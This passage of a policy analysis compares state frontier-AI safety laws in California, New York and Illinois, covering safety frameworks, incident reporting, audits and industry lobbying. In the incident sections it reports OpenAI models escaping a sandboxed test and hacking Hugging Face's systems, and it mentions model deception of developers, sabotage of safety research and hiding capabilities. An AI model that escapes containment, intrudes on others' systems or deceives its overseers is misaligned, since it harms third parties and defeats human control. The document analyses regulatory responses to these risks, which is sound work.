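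Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments that the Assembly committee reviewed. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It wanted the law to require more detail about tests and protections and to let regulators update the rules. The final text includes neither change, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

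SB 53 largely follows Anthropic's 2024 proposal that companies write their own safety protocols and the state check that companies publish these protocols and are honest about them. The law also gives companies 15 days to report incidents and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower rules, two requests from Anthropic that Wiener had not fully accepted in 2024.

The 15-day limit was already in Wiener's July 2025 version, so Anthropic's letter may well have been its source, although 15-day periods are common in regulation. The exclusion of contractors is weaker evidence because it came in amendments that the committee attributed to the bill's opponents, and by September Anthropic supported the bill.

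SB 53 does not include the shared liability for poor protocols that Anthropic wanted in 2024, though it leaves existing negligence law in place. KQED reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought SB 53 could go further. But he preferred it to the precise tests in the earlier bill, which he expected to go out of date quickly.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have qualified on both counts.

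SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of California's, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. Signing the European code has no such effect.

Anthropic is the only developer named in the committee's summary of positions. Trade associations represented Meta and Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include both companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet. It is difficult to tell which of the summer's cuts any particular member wanted, because an association speaks for many companies.

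### No minimum standard

SB 53's main weakness is that it sets no minimum level of safety. According to the committee's analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited.

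Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing any model that is highly capable of cyberattacks before its release. On 1 March the company finds that its new model is that capable, and a rival is about to release something similar. Releasing the model on 8 March without the tests would break the law. But the company could amend the framework on 5 March to promise outside testing "where appropriate", and still release on 8 March. Its transparency report would have to disclose that no outsiders took part. The company would then have until 4 April to publish the amended framework with a justification, which could be that competitors do not wait for such tests.

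The Attorney General might argue that the company had to follow the old framework until it published the new one. The company could avoid that dispute by publishing the amendment on 7 March. The statute gives no official the power to reject the company's reasons for the amendment, as long as they are not misleading.

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect on 14 May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, and four more versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company is learning from experience, but it also means the company may change or drop a promise before the model it was meant for is ready.

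Even when a framework stays the same, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company is following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The expert report had recommended both trust and verification, but the legislature removed the audits, one of the main means of verification.

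Defenders reply that disclosure will produce the evidence needed for better rules later. The think tank Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this and to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. In the example above, the public would at least learn that the company had dropped its outside tests three days before a release. Journalists could report it, and someone harmed by the model could cite it in court as evidence of negligence. Under a voluntary system, the company might never have explained the change.

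This is a good argument for the published frameworks and transparency reports. It is less convincing for incident reports and assessments of internal use, which are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in January 2027. Officials can learn from the full reports, but outside researchers will have much less information.

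### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company said it was keeping what had worked, improving the rest, and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the first version, Anthropic had listed capability levels and the protections each would require, and had promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review.

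In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. By his account, Anthropic argued that blindly following that principle while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, held that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better.

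Under SB 53, a company can make such a change if it publishes the new text and its reasons. The public may well learn more about Anthropic's risks from the new version. But a risk report is a weaker safeguard than a promise to stop, because the company can describe a danger accurately and carry on.

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had done so. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the allegation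 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy using indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, although it had no definitive way to measure it.

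The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's reasoning is also uneven. It cautiously treated the model as High when it was unsure about its cyber capability, but accepted indirect evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary when it could not measure autonomy directly.

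The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. To win a case, it would probably have to persuade a court that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly. The statute's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would not decide such a case, because it protects what a company says about its compliance and does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

### Whether legal force has made promises vaguer

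SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, and a pledge to pause development is the kind they would least want a court to enforce. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger levels.

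Competition is at least as good an explanation as SB 53, although the timing fits the law. Anthropic cited competition as a reason, and competition would have pushed companies in the same direction without the law. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to limit its legal risk, it would have had little reason to add risk reports and outside reviews to its policy, since these give the state more promises to enforce and more statements to check. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the law covers most of the leading American developers.

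The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that SB 53 gives companies less reason to clear up ambiguous wording in their safety frameworks in advance, even if they add no new ambiguities. Before 2026, such wording mainly embarrassed the company that wrote it, but now it can serve as a legal defence.

OpenAI's framework still had some effect on its conduct. In August 2026 the company said a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The announcement followed weeks of pressure. In July, Calvin and the Midas Project had told Fortune (2026) that other OpenAI models already appeared to have reached the framework's critical level, citing an attack on another company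 as evidence.

### The incident that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safety filters switched off. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities anyway. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

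No one had died or been injured, so the only category that might have applied was deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law exempts only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Even without an exemption, the incident would have qualified only if the models had deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk.

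The bill's earlier wording might have led to a different result. Wiener's July 2025 press release gave major cyberattacks and "loss of model control" as examples of incidents companies would have to report. In response to opponents, legislators later limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This change also weakens the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence, because a model escaping control without injuring anyone is the kind of warning regulators could learn most from.

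The attack led OpenAI to ask California in August 2026 to strengthen the law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might both improve safety and protect OpenAI from competitors. OpenAI had already spent heavily on similar controls. But unless legislators lowered the revenue threshold, the new costs would fall mainly on its large rivals rather than on start-ups.

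In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to carrying out SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the law eases a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. They regard it as a first step and say California needs better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that can fully automate AI research. They also treat how detailed a framework should be as an open question for the state. If officials asked for more detail, companies would have less room for vague promises, but the statute gives officials no clear power to insist on it.

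Several people who worked on the guide have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who also co-led the expert report behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They moved after finishing their work on the guide, so their new jobs are poor evidence that companies influenced it. The moves do show that few people have the relevant expertise and that ideas can pass easily between companies and the state.

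Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced another bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed it in *RTFB*, writing that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

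## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting to match California

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, mainly because it banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording. On 27 March 2026, she signed the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027.

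Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. Bores traced it to the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of those promises by skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents. He had shown the leading companies a draft about a year earlier, and another in December 2024. Some sent detailed comments, while others, including Californian venture capital groups, sent none and later spent heavily to defeat the bill.

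### The three versions

Hochul's office did not comment on the details of its draft, so outsiders know about it from people who read it and spoke to reporters. The main accounts are Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. The table compares them with the bill that legislators passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the final law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

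| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
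| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents to report | Harm, and events that showed a higher risk of it | Mostly events that had caused harm | Mostly events that had caused harm |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
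| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No |

The biggest loss in the rewriting was the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that its filters often fail to prevent this. Under the June bill, the company could not have released the model if the resulting risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release. Under the amended law, the company may release the model after publishing a summary of its findings, unless its own safety framework commits it not to.

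The ban was also broader than some reports suggested. It did not depend on the company's own conclusion about the risk, so the state could have challenged that conclusion. It covered internal use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing. But the bill did not define "unreasonable", and Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted such terms.

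The change in coverage mostly affects companies that spend heavily on training but sell little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up it thought was doing large training runs without revenue. Such a company must still report incidents under the amended law if its models pass the computing threshold, but only large developers face fines under the law for breaking these rules.

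Hochul removed the bill's coverage of distilled models, which are trained on the output of larger ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly used this technique, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook." That overstates the loss, because even under the June bill, the main duties applied to a company making distilled models only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

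The narrower definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. The June bill would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of mass harm, while the amended law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. Like California's rules, the amended law also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, although some accounts describe it as covering only events that have already caused harm.

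The June bill would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which fell below California's reporting threshold. The bill's list of incidents included a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. The bill would have been in force by then if legislators had not changed it.

City & State credits legislators with winning back the 72-hour deadline and some stronger wording. A framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" catastrophic risks, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Gounardes also pointed to the new office, which can write rules and demand further reports. Large developers must fund the office and register with it every two years, naming their main owners.

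In September 2025, Anthropic had similarly asked California to make SB 53 require more detail and let regulators update the rules. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic shaped New York's law, because the June bill already required detailed descriptions of safety tests and legislators had their own reasons to keep as much of that bill as they could.

### When the audit disappeared

Sources disagree about when a requirement for yearly outside audits was removed. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, from the law firm Cooley, attributes the change to the 2026 amendments. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from the policy-tracking firm MultiState, places it earlier.

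The bill texts show that MultiState is right. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, required an annual independent audit and a published report, but the version passed in June did not. Cooley seems to have combined the two versions, taking the audit and whistleblower rules from the March text and the fines from the June one.

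Legislators had weakened the bill before Hochul's draft. In March, the largest fine for a first violation was 5% of what a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or $50 million for a company that had spent $1 billion. By June it was $10 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement that a safety plan be specific enough for an outsider to easily tell whether the company had followed it. Bores said that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. CSIS noted that industry opposed audits, but that doesn't show who got the bill's audit requirement removed.

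### A second negotiation after the vote

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. A bill passed in June may not formally reach her until December, and she then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. Instead of vetoing it, she can agree on "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders. She signs the bill as passed, and when the legislature returns, they introduce a second bill to make the changes.

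Hochul sent back her draft of the RAISE Act with about ten days left. The sponsors could accept a weaker law or risk a veto, and one of Lapowsky's sources described the message as "Take it or leave it." Gounardes introduced the agreed text on 8 January, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act took effect on 19 March under its own terms, so its release ban appears to have been law for eight days before Hochul signed the replacement.

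This procedure gives lobbyists a second chance after they have lost in the legislature. They have months to prepare, they need to persuade one governor instead of majorities in two chambers, and the negotiations are private. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, reported that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators about the RAISE Act supported it. Such letters would have mattered less in December, when the sponsors had to bargain with Hochul.

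### What industry groups wanted

The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would be ineffective and stifle innovation. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025. Transformer found that the network had also spent more than $100,000 since June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Some of the advertisements gave people a form letter to send to the governor.

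Axios reported that other AI companies and start-ups, which it did not name, were urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Such a request would fit OpenAI's earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws and Anthropic's support for SB 53, but these positions don't show what either company told Hochul.

Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, had a more mixed position. Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53, and that Hochul's draft went further than it had sought. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky. Its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) praised the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

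### The campaign against Alex Bores

The dispute soon became part of an election. In October 2025 Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, and he became the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had launched it in August with more than $100 million. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It had opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the modified version, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

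Public First, a group run by the former congressman Brad Carson, formed to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson rejected the idea that the group was Anthropic's tool, telling Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic's gift. Anthropic donated as a company, whereas OpenAI's Brockman donated to Leading the Future as an individual.

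According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and groups including Public First Action spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote.

The result is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked, because Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, who supports AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had $19 million behind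 him by the end, so the effect of the attacks is hard to separate from the effect of that money.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and held $34 million in cash, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. That analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), linked the super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, lost in November, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

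### How far industry shaped the text

Most of New York's final wording almost certainly came from California. The amended law repeats SB 53's finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

When New York copied California's text, it also took on some of industry's influence. California's legislators had narrowed their incident rules to meet opponents' objections. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that it had written the RAISE Act's rule on stolen weights to close a loophole in California's approach. New York brought that loophole in with California's definition, so lobbyists who had helped win the concession in Sacramento would not have needed to ask for it again in Albany.

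It is much harder to show why Hochul chose California's text. Leading the Future began advertising against Bores the week she sent back her draft, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky suggested that the super PAC may have started early to influence her, and one source's "gut reaction" was that it had scared her. This is a guess, although the timing makes it plausible. Nearly all the spending on the race came after she had agreed to the deal, so that spending could have affected the wording only as a threat.

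Hochul also had donors on both sides. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that Bores co-hosted an October event that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

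If Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC wanted, she was not simply adopting that group's requests. But the claim comes from anonymous sources who disliked the draft, and other groups wanted her to veto the bill. She may also have wanted a law easier to defend, because President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws and some people were proposing SB 53 as a national model.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". If so, they might deter legislators from introducing bills, an effect that neither the RAISE Act's drafts nor the 2026 results can show.

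### Whether New York should have matched California

Matching California's law lets companies use the same definitions, frameworks and reports in both states. New York can also enforce rules that companies already follow in California, so its Attorney General can act if California's does not. This has some value, but Lapowsky called copying the law largely redundant. One of her sources complained that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become a ceiling.

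Consistency is a good reason to share definitions and paperwork but a weaker reason to remove the release ban, because a company could have obeyed both states' laws by following the stricter one. The final law also differs from California's on deadlines, fines and registration, so Hochul evidently did not think the two had to be identical. A better argument against the ban is that it would have let one state's courts decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, using a vague standard and with little scientific agreement on the question. Companies would probably not have withheld a model from New York alone, so those decisions could have affected the whole country. Legislators could have answered that objection by defining the standard more precisely, but the December deadline left them little time.

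Gounardes has since tried to restore the audit. In May 2026 he introduced a bill requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks (Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*). A developer could not make the verifier's pay depend on the findings, and from 2029 the state would have to accredit the verifiers. The bill's memo argues that voluntary commitments are "only as durable as the competitive pressures surrounding them". The bill was still in committee in November 2026. By then Illinois had enacted its own audit requirement.

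## Illinois: a proposed liability shield and required outside audits

In early 2026, Illinois legislators considered two bills about safety frameworks. SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published a framework. SB 3261, which Anthropic backed, would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their frameworks. Legislators then put the audit requirement into a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits.

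### Protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. They also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its safety assessments alongside the model.

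Suppose a company carelessly skips a cheap test, and its model later helps someone spread a pathogen that kills 100 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could sue the company for not taking reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove that the company knew of the risk and took it anyway, or that it had broken its own protocol. Because the bill protected companies only against the largest claims, the ordinary rules would have applied if the pathogen had harmed 99 people.

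The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, security and "whether and how" the company would use outside assessors. Nobody would have judged its quality. In 2024 Anthropic had proposed nearly the reverse to California, where a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol contributed to it.

A legislature that doesn't know enough to write good safety rules might reasonably offer companies liability protection in return for information or supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed such a trade in 2025, with developers accepting oversight by private bodies. Illinois would have received much less under SB 3444, which accepted compliance with another state's similar rules. California already required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company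 that obeyed California's law could probably have claimed the protection without publishing anything new.

Legal scholars sharply criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, so it is not limited to intentional or reckless conduct. She also thought it would be very hard to prove that a company had intended a harm involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Miller (2026) reported in *It’s just a bill* that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considered the bill a contender for the worst state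 AI bill ever.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

An OpenAI spokesperson said in April that the company supported approaches like SB 3444 because they focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use the technology. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also testified for the bill, arguing for a federal framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, told Munis that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

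One part of the bill closely matched OpenAI's request to California in Lehane's letter of August 2025. A developer that had already written a similar protocol would qualify for the protection if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had requested this unusual pair of conditions six months before Cunningham filed the bill. The match is good evidence that OpenAI's ideas reached the bill, but it doesn't show who wrote the liability clause.

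In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on liability for support. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

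This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Publishing a protocol was only a condition for the liability protection, so without that protection the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI may still have sincerely wanted consistent rules across the country, since it argued for them both before and after the retreat.

SB 3444 never left committee. It missed a deadline on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, and went back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Five days later Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

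### How SB 3261 became SB 315

SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was the strictest of the three bills. Like California's law, it called safety frameworks an industry best practice, but it required much more than that practice. A large developer's plan had to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if followed, and the developer could not use or release a model that posed such a risk. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Hochul had it removed.

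The bill also covered chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. It required their providers to publish a plan for protecting children, follow it, and report a child's death or injury within 15 days. The Attorney General could seek up to $50,000 for each breach of these duties, but the bill did not give families a new right to sue. These provisions were narrower than Munis reported; its account said developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

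SB 3261 went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February, and SB 315 took its place in May. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, put the new text into a bill that had been idle since April 2025. SB 315 looks like a combination of the audit from SB 3261 and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill resembling California's law that Edly-Allen had filed on 3 February. SB 315 has the same title and supervising agency as SB3312, whose official summary does not mention an audit. Transformer, which Miller quotes, is only partly right to treat SB 315 as SB 3261 under a new number.

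| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from developers | OpenAI, which later disowned the liability clause | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Safety framework | Needed only to get liability protection | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes | No | No |
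| Rules on harm to children | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine for a frontier developer | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The rules on reporting incidents also changed, which the table doesn't show. SB 3261 would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. SB 315 uses California's narrower definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days.

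### How the audit works

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of large frontier developers, which it defines as California does, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. If a company first qualifies as a large developer after that date, it has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

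The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent, have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which largely repeats California's rules on publishing and following a framework, reporting on new models and internal use, and avoiding misleading statements. The audit does not cover the duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

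The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor must sign a report stating whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

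Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. They may have to rely on the report without seeing some of the evidence behind it. SB 3261 would have let the Attorney General inspect the full text.

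Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law. Skipping the audit and breaking the framework both carry a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable audit report could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case, but it does not lead to a fine by itself.

### What an audit can establish

The audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises, so its value depends on how those promises are worded. Suppose a framework says, "We may seek outside advice before releasing a high-risk model," and the company releases such a model without consulting anyone. The auditor can confirm this from the company's contracts and emails, but no evidence could prove a breach, because "may" makes seeking advice optional. The company would also have complied if it had consulted only one friendly professor.

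Suppose the company commits in its framework to have two outside biosecurity experts test every high-risk model for at least ten days before release. The auditor can check the experts' qualifications, their contracts and the records of when they used the model. If the experts got access on 1 May and the company released the model on 8 May, the experts had seven days, and the auditor would have to decide whether the three missing days were a material deviation. If they were, the published report would have to describe the shortfall and give the company's explanation, unless a redaction was justified. The Attorney General could then seek a fine.

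Even in the second case, the auditor doesn't have to say whether ten days was long enough, whether the experts ran the right tests, or whether the company should have released the model, so a company can pass its audit with a poor framework or fail with a good one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but warns that several developers make commitments too vague to audit, such as "may also solicit external expert input".

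SB 3261 would have partly addressed vague promises by requiring the auditor to list every promise too unclear to check, which would have embarrassed a company that relied on the word "may". SB 315 dropped this requirement, so its audit makes only precise promises riskier for a company. An auditor could still object that a framework covers one of the ten required subjects in too little detail, but the law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one.

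The audit should still fix a serious weakness in California's law. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, and the public could not see the internal evidence. An auditor would have had access to that evidence and had to state a conclusion in a signed report. A court could disagree with the conclusion, but the report would inform it better than contradictory press statements from a company and a watchdog.

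An auditor can also establish which version of a framework was in force on the day of a release. This would make it harder for a company to obscure when it made a convenient amendment, although the amendment would remain legal. Developers will still set their own targets, as chemical firms did under Responsible Care, but they will no longer be the only ones judging their progress.

### Whether anyone can do the audits

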